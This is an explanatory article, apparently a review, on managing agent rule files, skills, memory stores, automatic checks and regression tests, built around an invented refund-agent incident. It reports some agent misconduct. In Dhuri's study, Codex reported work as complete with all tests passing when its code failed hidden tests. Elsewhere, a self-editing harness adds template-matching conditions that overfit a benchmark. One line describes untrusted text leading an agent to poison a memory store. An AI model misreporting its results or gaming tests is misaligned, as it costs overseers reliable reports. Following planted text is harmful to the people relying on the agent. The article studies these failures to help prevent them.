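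*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), which reviews several of these studies, calls the evidence on rule files mixed. Most of the findings are compatible, though, because agents can follow a rule nearly every time without finishing more tasks. If 2 in every 100 tasks involve refunds, even a perfect refund rule could raise the overall success rate by at most 2 percentage points. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks, so a study of ordinary size would miss the refund rule's effect. McMillan's result is also compatible, because it concerns how to arrange a rule file, not whether having one improves the work.

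### When an agent follows the wrong rule

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports a failure that came from an agent following a written rule. Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word rule file and a set of small programs to extend. The file told them to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a service from carrying out the same request twice. It also told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Three agents left the keys out, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex added them, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

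In 11 of its 36 steps with the rule file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The code did pass the tests Codex had written itself. Dhuri ran each case only once, and the 11 steps come from four programs, so it isn't clear how often Codex would repeat this. Still, the result limits the conclusions readers can draw from McMillan's finding on contradictions, because a conflict over a comment leaves the program working, whereas this one changed the program's requirements.

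The refund rule could cause similar trouble if the rule file already says to pass customers' figures to the payment tool unchanged.

### What automatic checks add

An agent that usually follows each rule can still often break at least one when many rules apply. If 20 rules apply to a task and the agent follows each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all 20 in about 67% of tasks ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$).

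As it happens, 67.0% is also the share of code changes without a violation when Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, gave an agent its rules only as text. ContextCov is a system that turns such rules into code. It works in three stages:

1. A language model rewrites each instruction so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only.
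2. The system sorts the instruction by what a check would have to inspect (commands, code patterns or the structure of the program), and a coding agent writes the check.
3. The checks run while the agent works. If it tries a forbidden command, the command fails with a message naming the rule. The agent can then correct itself, with up to five rounds of feedback.

Some rules depend on a programmer's intent, so no fixed test can check them. ContextCov passes these rules to a language model, which can warn the agent but not block it.

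Sharma tested the system on 300 SWE-bench tasks. With the checks, 88.3% of the final changes had no violation, and the overall share of tasks solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. In pylint, the project with the most checks, the number of tasks solved fell from three of six to none. The median run took 240 seconds instead of 185. Sharma also tried having a second language model review each change against the rule file, but only 50.3% of those changes had no violation, a lower share than with no reviewer.

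The 88.3% is somewhat inflated because the same checks both guided the agent and scored it. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code, they judged 82.8% to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. ContextCov is deliberately strict in some cases. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. A coding agent can usually work around a false alarm easily, but one that blocks a refund agent might leave a customer waiting.

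### Which rules code can enforce

Many rules have no ready-made check. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, took security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in setting that could enforce each one. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had one, depending on how closely the setting had to match the rule. For example, a permission setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in settings match commands and file paths but don't search contents for secrets.

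Yan's count leaves out hooks and any other code a company would have to add, such as a secret scanner. The share of rules that some check could enforce must therefore be higher, but the study doesn't establish by how much. Yan also points out that the two kinds of rule look identical in the file. A developer who writes "never" can't tell from the file whether anything other than the model will act on it.

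Dhuri's experiment included an enforcement gate, a filter between the agents and a simulated service. The agents seldom made forbidden requests, and the gate blocked every one that reached it. There were too few of these requests to tell whether the rule file reduced their number.

A company may also prefer to leave some rules unenforced. *ZORO* (2026) describes a tool that enforces a user's chosen rules on a coding agent. One person in its user study enforced rules about the appearance of charts but left rules about database queries unenforced so that the agent could choose the best approach to them.

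### Lessons that only text can carry

Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs, works around the gap, and leaves this out of its final report. Code can detect the missing file, but it can't easily judge whether the omission matters to the reader. Yan gives a similar example, the rule "never put customer secrets in logs", which requires the model to judge which information is secret and which of its outputs count as logs.

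A written instruction is the practical way to pass on such a lesson, but it may work less well than the best compliance figures suggest. *Precedent or Intent?* tested two narrow coding conventions, which take much less judgement to follow than a lesson of this kind. More text is also not always better. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skills, AGENTS.md files and prompts to avoid bloated context.

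### Permissions, tools and training

Taking away a permission is an easy and effective fix when the agent doesn't need the action. The shop's refund agents need to send money, so the shop could only limit the permission, for example to refunds under $100. That would stop a mistaken payment of $4,000, but it wouldn't have prevented the original incident, in which the payments were too small.

A change to the tool can make this error impossible. Renaming the field from "amount" to "amount_in_cents" would help, although the agent could still put 40 in it. A better version would take the number of an approved refund instead of an amount, then look up the sum and convert it. The agent could no longer confuse dollars with cents because it wouldn't send a figure. The payment interface probably belongs to another company, so the shop would have to write a small program that sits between the agents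 and the interface, and block the agents from reaching the interface directly.

Training is the least practical option for this shop, which rents its model. It also suits some lessons better than others. Zhang and colleagues expect models to absorb general coding advice, but they think prohibitions that reflect a company's own priorities will still need to be stated. Their experiments didn't test this forecast, though it seems right for the refund case. A developer could train a model to look for units before it sends money, but this shop's approval limits would be poorly suited to training because the shop may change them next month.

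### The refund rule against a payment check

If the shop can't change the tool yet, it can add a check that allows a refund payment only if it exactly matches the amount someone approved and nothing has already been sent under that approval. In the original incident, the agent was sending 40 cents when the approved amount was 4000 cents, so this check would have blocked all 14 payments, while a simple upper limit would have let them through.

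| Situation | Written conversion rule | Check against the approved amount |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends 40 for a $40 refund | Prevents it if the agent follows the rule | Blocks it |
| The agent converts twice and sends 400,000 | Prevents it if the agent checks where the figure came from | Blocks it |
| The agent sends the correct refund twice | Doesn't help | Blocks the repeat |
| Someone approved $400 by mistake | Doesn't help | Lets it through |
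| The refund is in yen | Doesn't apply | Works if the approval records the currency and the right unit |
| The agent pays a supplier | Doesn't apply | Works only if the shop extends it to suppliers |

The check works only if the approved amount comes from somewhere other than the agent's own payment request. If the agent fills in both figures and writes 40 each time, they will match and the wrong payment will go through. The check also has to run before the payment, though a later comparison could still have raised an alarm after the first customer was $39.60 short, before the total shortfall reached $554.40.

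The written rule is less reliable than an automatic check. In *Precedent or Intent?*, the coding agents followed the rule 59 times in 60. If the refund agents did the same, a shop that sends 3,000 refunds a month could still get 50 of them wrong. But a check that only rejects payments leaves the agent to guess at a correct amount or give up. The shop can avoid this by putting the lesson in the error message, for example "Approved: 4000 cents ($40.00). You requested 40 cents ($0.40)." The agent then gets the information when it needs it, and the rule file doesn't need the whole explanation.

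### A procedure for choosing

1. Ask whether the agent needs the action at all. If it doesn't, remove the permission.
2. If it does, see whether a change to the tool would make the mistake impossible, and make that change if the company controls the tool or can put its own program in front of it.
3. Otherwise, ask whether code can tell a wrong action from a right one using information it can get. If so, write a check. Have it block actions that are costly or hard to undo, flag the rest, and explain the correction in its message.
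4. If telling them apart takes judgement, write the lesson as text. Put it in the rule file if it applies to most jobs, or in a skill if it applies to one kind of task.
5. If text is the only option and a single mistake would be serious, have a person approve the action as well.
6. Report a general weakness in the model to its developer, and keep the local fix until tests show that a new version doesn't need it.

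## Storing, versioning and delivering the rules

Suppose the shop has no payment check yet. On Monday, 2 November 2026, it gives its agents the short version of its refund rule, "multiply refund amounts by 100". On Thursday an engineer points out that the payment interface already returns amounts in cents, and at noon the shop switches to the longer rule with the *Unless* field. A week later an accountant finds that one customer received $4,000 instead of $40 on that Thursday afternoon.

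If the agent was following the short version, the shop has already fixed the cause. If it had the longer rule and disregarded it, the shop needs something stronger than a written rule. To tell which happened, someone has to find out what the rule said at the time, who changed it and why, and which version that run used. The shop also needs a way to restore the earlier version if a change makes things worse.

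The record of which rule version a run used is easy to lose. Many harnesses load a rule file only at the start of a session, so an agent that started on Thursday morning could still be using Monday's text that afternoon, even if the rule had changed since the session began. The date of an action, such as a payment, therefore doesn't show which version the agent had. The harness has to write the rule's version into the trace when it loads the rule. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls research on this kind of audit sparse. It points out that if nobody recorded provenance at the time, an auditor can inspect a record's current value but can't trace its part in a past action.

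A rollback can restore one rule or the whole memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores the whole memory. Every write to the agent's memory adds an event to an append-only log, and a version is a snapshot of the whole memory after a given event. To roll back, the system picks a snapshot and limits all later reads to it. This suits a shop that knows when its memory went bad but not which entry is at fault. It goes too far for a single bad rule, because it also removes any good rules added since the snapshot. Neither kind of rollback changes text that a running session has already loaded, so the shop would also have to restart those sessions.

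### A record for the refund rule

The shop could keep a record like this one, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | REFUND-UNITS, which stays the same if the title or file name changes |
| Version | 2, published 5 November 2026 at 12:00, replacing version 1 |
| Text | The *When*, *DoNot*, *Unless*, *Instead* and *ApplyAt* fields |
| Incident | 14 customers each received $0.40 instead of $40, with links to the traces and payment records |
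| Reason for the rule | The interface takes cents, and nothing in the agent's context gave the unit |
| Reason for this version | Version 1 would multiply amounts that were already in cents |
| Author and approver | The support worker who found the cause, and the engineer who checked the rule |
| Owner | The payments team |
| Assumes | Version 3 of the payment interface, and the model version named in the traces |
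| Review when | The interface or model changes, the shop starts refunding in another currency, or an agent follows the rule and still pays the wrong amount |

The two assumptions can fail in different ways. A new interface could make the rule false, for example by taking amounts in dollars. A new model can't change the unit, but it might no longer need the rule or follow it less reliably. The reason matters mostly to whoever later decides whether to delete the rule.

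*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with similar records. Each record has its content, a type (such as guideline or fact), the condition that triggers it, the task and session it came from, whether a person or a program created it, an owner, and a setting for who can see it. Guidelines also have a rationale and a running count of the successes and failures that support them. The shop would benefit from keeping the same count, which would currently be one finding. The paper's list doesn't include the interface version or the events that should prompt a review.

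Agents don't need most of a rule's record. A refund agent has no use for the owner's name, for example, so the shop can keep the full record in one place and send agents only the identifier, version and text. Because the identifier and version are then in the agent's context, the trace shows which version of the rule it had.

### Rules in a code repository

Software teams already track changes to text with Git. Each saved change (a commit) records the author, the time, the lines that changed and a message that can explain why. A later commit can undo the change without erasing the history.

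OpenAI's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that kept all its agents' guidance this way. Three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line of code. After five months the product had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes).

The team first tried putting everything in one big AGENTS.md. The file left less room for the task and the code, and when everything in it was marked as important, agents couldn't tell what mattered. Old rules piled up and people stopped maintaining them. A single block of text was also hard to check with a program.

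The team then cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a folder of structured documents. These include product specifications, reference material, plans with decision logs, and design documents marked as verified or unverified. In the shop's case, AGENTS.md might contain the line "Before sending a payment, read docs/payments/refunds.md", and that file would hold the rule.

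Automated checks test whether the documents are current, linked to each other and correctly structured. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match how the code behaves and opens pull requests to fix them. For the refund rule, a check could confirm that the record names an owner and that its interface version matches the one in the shop's payment settings. Neither method could easily discover that the payment company had changed the unit, because that company's code isn't in the repository.

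These agents effectively have no access to anything outside the repository, such as a chat thread or an engineer's memory, so the team moved more and more of that information into it. A coding agent that works in the repository where its rules are stored gets the rules and the code from the same commit, so one identifier in the trace covers both. But if the agent works on a branch (a separate line of changes) created before Thursday, it will have Monday's rule until somebody updates the branch.

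The team puts few restrictions on changes. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. Lopopolo argues that with so many changes "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes fewer changes. It would also be a bad policy for the shop's refund rule, because the shop can lose thousands of dollars before anyone corrects a wrong edit. The shop could let agents merge changes to most documents but require a person's approval for the payments folder.

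This is one team's account of its own work, published by the company that sells Codex. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, Böckeler (2026) notes the company's interest and finds too little in the post about how the team verified that the product did what it should. Böckeler also observes that the approach sounds like much more work than maintaining a set of rule files. The post does not compare the approach with the old AGENTS.md, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

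### Rules in a managed memory store

A repository suits agents that write code, but an agent that handles refunds may have no reason to open one, and the support staff who correct it may never have used Git. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, instead has memory stores, which are collections of text documents and are currently in beta. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each store attached to a session appears to the agent as a folder, which it reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. The harness adds a description of each store to the agent's instructions, but the agent has to open the documents itself.

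The company sets each store to read-only or read-write for each session, and the file system enforces the setting, so any attempt to write to a read-only store fails. A session can have up to eight stores. The shop could attach a read-only store of approved rules to every refund session, along with a read-write store for the agents' own notes. It would have to set the rules store to read-only itself, because read-write is the default. Refund agents read messages from strangers all day, and an earlier version of the guide warned that an attacker could use untrusted text to get an agent to write malicious content into a store, which later sessions would trust.

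Every change to a document creates a new version, and nobody can alter old versions except to redact them. If an agent has saved a customer's card number, for example, redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: an agent's session, a human user, an API key (a credential that lets a program use the service) and a service account. When an agent makes the change, the entry identifies the session but not the person who started it, so a reviewer has to look up the session to learn more. If three engineers share an API key, the entry won't show which of them made a change.

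The service has no restore command. To go back to an old version, someone retrieves it and writes its text into the document again, which adds a new version. The service may delete versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a document still in use. A company that wants a longer history has to export it. Thirty days is short for investigations. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attack built up in small steps can go unrecognised for six months.

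| Need | Code repository | Anthropic's memory store |
|---|---|---|
| The text on a past date | Full history | At least 30 days, or longer if exported |
| Who changed it | The commit's author | Session, user, API key or service account |
| Why | The commit message, if it explains the change | A line in the document, if someone adds one |
| The version a run used | The commit's identifier, if the harness records it | The session's events include what the agent read |
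| Going back | A new commit that undoes the change | Writing the old text back |
| When a change reaches agents | When they load an updated copy | When they next open the document |

In Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and Wisedocs says it verifies documents 30% faster. The announcement doesn't explain what either company compared, so these figures can't show how much memory contributed. They also aren't evidence about version history or permissions.

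The shop can use both designs. It could keep the full history in a repository, where a person approves each change and records the reason, and have a small program copy the approved text into the read-only store. The agents would then never need access to the repository.

### When two agents edit the same rule

Suppose two agents read a shared document that contains the rule "Convert dollars to cents". The first adds an exception for figures from the payment interface and saves the document. The second adds an exception for yen to its earlier copy and saves the whole document, which erases the first agent's exception. The next agent that looks up an original charge may then multiply 4000 by 100.

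A content-hash condition prevents this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and any change to the text gives a different code. Anthropic's service uses SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long. When the second agent saves, it sends along the hash of the text it originally read, and the service applies the change only if

$$H(\text{text stored now}) = H(\text{text the agent read})$$

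Here the first agent's edit has changed the stored text, so the hashes differ and the service rejects the second agent's update. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, the error message doesn't include the current text, so the agent has to read the document again, add the yen exception to the newer version and retry. Programmers call this optimistic concurrency because nobody has to lock the document while editing it. The condition is optional, and an update without it goes through even if the stored text has changed.

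Git offers similar protection. It normally rejects changes from a copy that lacks the latest commits, and when two people have changed the same lines, someone has to resolve the conflict.

Both methods protect text but don't check its meaning. When the second agent retries, it could read the new version and still leave out the first agent's exception. If the two agents write contradictory rules in separate documents, both hashes match and both rules are saved.

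### NASA's unread lessons

Even if a company does all of this well, people may not use the rules. NASA has run a database of lessons from its projects since the 1990s, and two official reviews ten years apart found that many managers didn't use it.

The first came after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft and investigators worried that projects were ignoring past lessons. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, surveyed 192 managers of about 240 programmes and projects (*Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process*, 2001). NASA's guidelines told managers to consult the database before major milestones, but GAO's *NASA: Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002) reports that 27% of the managers hadn't known it existed. Fifty-eight per cent said NASA's processes and systems didn't let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time.

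NASA's database held more than 900 lessons, and nobody reviewed them for relevance after they went in. One official said it took about two weeks to go through them. A manager complained of having to "weed through all the irrelevant lessons" to find the few "jewels". NASA counted how often people opened the database but not how often a project applied a lesson.

NASA then improved the search function. For the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), auditors asked the managers of 28 recent projects about the database. Sixteen had used it and six found it useful. One manager found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Six of NASA's ten centres didn't cross-reference the lessons to their engineering standards, which engineers were already using. The auditors questioned whether the system was worth its cost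 of about $750,000 a year. NASA's chief engineer thought it was, citing monthly usage figures.

Some of NASA's problems were specific to people. Managers had little time, and some feared that admitting mistakes would hurt their careers. An agent has no career to protect, and a harness can add a lesson to its context automatically. The reviews also relied largely on managers' opinions, so they can't show how many failures the lessons would have prevented. But irrelevant lessons hinder agents too, and the same measurement mistake is easy to make. The number of times agents opened the file could be as uninformative as NASA's usage figures, so the shop should count the refunds in which an agent had the rule and acted on it.

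### Getting the right rule to the agent

The simplest method is to load the rule into every session. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) does this in its experiments because its rules apply to every coding task, so the agent has nothing to select. The method fails when a company uses it for all its rules. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI found that its agents missed key constraints in a very long file. This may still be consistent with McMillan's result on file length, because McMillan tested a single easy rule, while the OpenAI agents had to work out which of many rules applied.

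Loading rules by task keeps the context short. With skills, the agent first sees only a name and a description for each, and opens the full text if it judges the skill relevant. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested how well this works as a library grows. They gave three models 82 tasks, each with the skills it needed, and then added irrelevant skills. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, 53.3% with 100 added, and 27.4% with 1,000 added. In 51.6% of the runs with 1,000 added, they opened no skills.

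The models could still recognise the right skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them to choose skills from the same library of 1,000 without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. The agents mostly failed to look for skills while working on a task. In a smaller test of ten tasks, hiding the irrelevant descriptions while keeping the list equally long largely solved the problem, so the length of the list wasn't the main cause.

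A company could easily miss this failure because it may have little effect on how many tasks the agent solves. In a separate test, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills reduced the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81.3% to 30.9%, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. A strong model can often make a chart without a skill that explains how, but it can't work out that this shop's interface takes cents if that fact appears only in the skill.

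A partial remedy is to have a separate step choose up to five skills before the agent starts. With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, this raised one model's success rate from 42.7% to 58.5%. It also cut the text the models processed per run by nearly three quarters. Choosing the skills took a median of 19 seconds. But this step can leave out a skill the agent later needs.

A shop with a dozen skills is far from that scale, and how large is too large for a library isn't settled. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which skill selection held up with 16 to 64 skills, weakened at around 128 and dropped sharply at 256. According to the survey, the threshold depends on factors such as description length and how much the skills overlap.

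Small libraries can also fail if a task needs several skills. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of opening each of four skills, it opens all four only about 13% of the time ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$). This example comes from *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a published plan for 20,400 trials on what makes agents open a skill, which has no results yet. Lee, Lulla and colleagues point out that the agent decides from the name and description, so improving the text inside an unopened skill changes nothing. For the refund skill, "Use before sending any refund: units and amounts" is a better description than "Payment guidance" because it includes when to open the skill.

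An agent can open a skill and still misuse it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had skills, often because they followed it mechanically and missed a condition. An agent would make this mistake if it converted dollars to cents but skipped the *Unless* field.

The third method is search, in which a program compares the current situation with all the stored rules and gives the agent the closest matches. The result depends on when the search runs and what it compares. *SkillAny* (2026) describes an agent that had to set the homepage link on its profile on GitLab, a site for software projects. The library contained a skill for this, but the agent was on a page that listed projects, so the search returned skills for browsing projects. In other cases the library had no suitable skill, but the search still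 returned loosely related ones because it had no minimum score for a match.

A refund agent could fail in the same way. If the search runs when a customer writes "my lamp arrived broken", it will probably find rules about damaged goods. The rule about cents matters several steps later, just before the refund call. The *ApplyAt* field already records when the rule applies, so the harness should search again at that point, using the action the agent is about to take.

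Old records can also keep a rule from appearing in search results. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a one-line preference, "always target Java 11", that stops appearing because a week of detailed tool records matches the queries better. They recommend storing records of events separately from facts and procedures. A search index can also become out of date. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) finds that existing systems still lack a general way to keep indexes and descriptions up to date as a library changes. If the shop adds version 2 of the rule to the store but the index still holds the old text, agents will keep getting version 1.

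The shop can avoid all of these choices for the refund rule. Its refund agents need the rule in nearly every session, so it belongs in the text they always load. If the shop also has a general support agent that sends a refund once a week, the harness can add the rule whenever that agent is about to call the refund tool. Lee and colleagues note that when a missed skill would matter, a developer can supply the procedure directly or require the agent to open it.

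### A shared layer between agents and storage

So far the shop has had one kind of agent and one place for its rules. Jayaram and colleagues at IBM Research consider companies that use agents from several suppliers, each with its own way of remembering. They propose *middleware*, a layer of software between the agents and their memory stores. It would act as a standard interface, like the ones databases have so that each application doesn't need its own.

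They describe a gap between learning and governance. The memory inside an agent's own harness is close to the work, so it can pick up detailed lessons from failures, but it is often private, hard to inspect and tied to one tool. Large platforms' memory services have better controls, but many of them focus on personal preferences and continuity between sessions and don't extract lessons from failures. In their example, a coding agent learns from a failure that nobody should copy one service's test configuration to the live system. If the lesson stays in one developer's harness, colleagues' agents never see it, the team can't correct it, and it disappears when the developer switches tools. A platform's memory service would not have extracted the lesson from the failure, although it would have let the team manage it.

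Anthropic's memory stores narrow this gap, but only for agents that run on Anthropic's service. Agents can write lessons into the stores as they work, while the company controls access and keeps a history. A process called "dreaming" can later consolidate those notes.

The proposed layer has six jobs:

- work with different agents and different kinds of storage, so that changing one doesn't affect the other
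- connect to each agent through whatever means it already has, such as hooks, skills or instruction files
- keep the memories of different users, teams and companies apart
- decide whether each new lesson should be added, merged with an old one, replace it, wait in quarantine or be rejected
- share lessons only when someone chooses to, with a record of where they came from
- handle approval, expiry and deletion

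The fourth job compares what the lessons mean, so it deals with a problem that hash conditions don't solve. Jayaram and colleagues also want the layer to treat a new lesson as a transaction. A failed merge shouldn't leave a half-finished rule where agents can find it, and a lesson awaiting approval shouldn't influence any agent.

An open-source system called altk-evolve implements part of this. It works with four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and three kinds of storage. Agents can retrieve, save, publish and delete memories, but merging and inspecting them is done with separate tools meant for people. The system does not yet have role-based access, formal transactions, full audit trails or rules for how long to keep a memory.

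In a first test, the system drew guidelines from one set of tasks in AppWorld, a public benchmark of multi-step tasks, and gave them to an agent running GPT-4.1 on a different set. The agent completed 73.2% of tasks, up from 69.6% without memory. It completed every task in 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0%, with most of that gain in the hardest scenarios. Jayaram and colleagues call the results preliminary. They compared the system with an agent that had no memory, so a plain rule file with the same guidelines might have done as well. The test also covered only learning, not finding a bad rule, tracing it to its author or withdrawing it from four different agents.

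## Testing a rule before agents rely on it

The shop's first refund rule, "multiply refund amounts by 100", would have passed the most obvious test, rerunning the 14 failed refunds, because the agent never looked up the original charge in any of them. A rerun can show that a rule fixes the old failure, but the shop has to test the rule on other tasks to find any new failures it causes.

A full test has five steps:

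1. Replay the incident without the rule, to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Replay it with the rule, and change nothing else.
3. Run other tasks with and without the rule, to catch damage.
4. Try the rule on a small share of real work. Engineers call this a canary test, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
5. Give the rule to all the agents it is meant for, and keep a way to undo the change.

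The first step is to run the agent without the rule, because the model or the tools may have changed since the incident and the failure may no longer happen. If the agent now gets the refund right without the rule, it will probably also get it right with the rule, even if the rule does nothing. Comparing runs with and without the rule can also show later that an old rule is no longer needed.

### Turning the incident into a test case

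A test case needs a starting state, a task and a way to judge the result. For the refund incident, the starting state is a copy of the customer's order and of everything the agent had loaded, plus a stand-in for the payment interface that records requests without moving money. The task is the customer's original message. The test passes if the stand-in records exactly one refund of 4000 cents. The agent's report isn't good evidence, because the interface also reports success when it pays $0.40.

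The shop can then add similar cases in which the right answer differs:

| Case | Correct request | Mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is owed $40 (the incident) | 4000 | Sending 40 |
| Full refund, and the agent looks up a charge of 4000 | 4000 | Converting twice and sending 400,000 |
| Half of a looked-up charge of 4000 | 2000 | Sending 200,000 |
| The customer is owed $0.40 | 40 | Treating every 40 as the old error |
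| Refund of 4,000 yen | 4000 | Applying the dollar rule to yen |
| The customer asks how long refunds take | No payment | Sending a refund, or declining to answer |

An agent that followed the short rule to the letter would pass the first case and fail the second, third and fifth.

The shop can make the incident a permanent test case by storing it with the rule's record and rerunning it after every change to the rules, the tools or the model. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed a case of this kind in *SEAGym*, a test environment for agents that improve by changing their own harness. In the main experiment, a method called AHE edited a harness 20 times, and the researchers replayed the same 80 tasks on six saved versions. The agent failed one programming task because it left an extra compiled file in the output folder, and AHE turned that failure into a rule about cleaning up before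 submitting. The agent failed the task on the first three versions and passed on the fourth, which had the rule. It crashed on the fifth because of an unrelated fault and passed again on the sixth. The replay shows only one result per version, so luck may have played a part.

A rule that passes its test cases with one model may fail them with another. A harness that AHE developed with a DeepSeek model raised GLM-5.1's score on unseen tasks by 7.3 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. These differences amount to only four and two of the 55 tasks, but they are a reason to rerun the test cases when the model changes.

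Test cases can also mislead if their wording never varies. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, used a benchmark in which every request to write a test followed the same template. The program improving the harness added a condition that recognised these requests by the template's phrases. The condition would have worked on the whole benchmark but failed on a request worded differently. When the researchers paraphrased the requests, such conditions no longer appeared. The shop should write some of its test messages as "I'd like my money back" or "you charged me twice", because the agent may apply the rule only when it sees the word "refund".

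### Changes that break earlier work

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much damage harness changes can do when nobody tests them on earlier work. They had two automatic methods improve a small coding harness on one type of task and then on another. With one method, the agent reached the point of fixing 94% of SWE-Bench bugs, but after five more rounds on a benchmark for adding features, it fixed 32% of them.

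The researchers linked 87.1% of the newly failing cases to checks, constraints and reminders that suited the new task but conflicted with the old one. The most harmful came from the benchmark on writing tests, where an agent should change only test files. One method therefore added a check that rejected any submission that changed other files. When Zhao and colleagues put a similar check into a harness that had fixed 96% of the SWE-Bench bugs, the share fell to 0%, because fixing a bug requires changing the program. The check worked as written, so it would have passed a test on the new task alone.

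Other additions did less harm. A new workflow from the feature benchmark, which also blocked some network commands, cut the share to 66% and more than tripled the time per task. Reminders about time limits left the share at 96%, but the agent took 79% longer, which a company that tracks only success rates would miss.

These drops are probably larger than most companies would see. AI agents made all the changes, without seeing results from the earlier task type while they worked on the next, and each SWE-Bench score was measured on the same 50 tasks that the methods had learned from. Still, a person who adds a check after an incident may also be thinking only of the task that failed.

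In SEAGym, the agent solved 34 of the 80 replayed tasks with the original harness and 42 with the fourth saved version, but only 6 with the fifth, because a single fault crashed 66 of the 80 runs. AHE had changed the code that inserts reminders into the conversation, and the messages no longer had the format that the rest of the harness required. A first repair fixed only part of the format. After a second repair, the final version solved 43 tasks, with 5 crashes.

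Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the collapse. It would also have shown a net gain of 9 tasks without revealing that the agent newly solved 13 and could no longer solve 4. The shop should therefore compare results case by case and record whether each failed run crashed or gave a wrong answer. If 66 runs crash with the same error, the rule's wording is probably not at fault.

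Adding to an agent system can make it worse at earlier tasks, even if nothing is removed. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave agents more tools, skills or specialist agents in stages and reran earlier tasks after each stage. The largest losses in their summary table were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. These are relative changes, so a fall from 100 solved tasks to 96 is a 4% loss. An overview figure in the same paper gives larger losses of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%.

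The loss for specialist agents is less certain than it looks, because a handful of tasks could account for a large relative drop. In those tests, a lead agent had to delegate all the work, and with the full pool of specialists it completed fewer than 9% of the tasks before any adaptation. In one of the two environments, it failed earlier tasks mostly because it stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before. The benchmark adds capabilities rather than rules, so it doesn't measure what a new rule would do. Its results are still a reason to rerun the refund cases when the shop gives its agents a new tool.

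Replaying old tasks helps only if they include the kind of work that the change breaks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol edited its own harness for a new type of task, and each new batch came with the results of 20 old tasks. The last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible in GAIA2, a benchmark set in simulated apps, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the old tasks in that batch belonged to that category.

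A random sample can easily miss a category like this. If 5% of the shop's jobs involve another currency, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). The shop would do better to choose at least one case of each kind of work by hand.

### Gains that shrink on new tasks

Rules can also perform better in testing than in later use, because the test tasks resemble the ones that led to the rules. Zheng and colleagues tested three methods on three sets of tasks. They used the first set to help choose which version of the harness to report. The second set had new tasks from the same sources, and the third had tasks from other fields.

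| Method | What it changes | Set used to choose the version | New tasks, same sources | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | The whole harness | +17.1 points | +9.1 | +6.3 |
| TF-GRPO | A store of lessons for particular kinds of task | +17.1 | +3.6 | −2.5 |
| ACE | A short list of general working habits | +2.9 | +3.6 | +2.5 |

Part of the shrinkage comes from picking the version with the highest score, which often had some luck on the tasks used to pick it. The task sets are also small. A gain of 17.1 points is 6 of 35 tasks, and a loss of 2.5 points is 2 of 80, so it isn't clear that TF-GRPO made the agent worse in other fields. Its lessons were more specific than ACE's, though, so it makes sense that they would help less elsewhere.

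Xu cites five earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. In Xu's own test with GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the evolved harness beat the original by an average of 12.47 points on five benchmarks not used to develop it. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90 because the new harness shortened very long search results that had made the original crash. The fix was general, but it helped only where that problem was common. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

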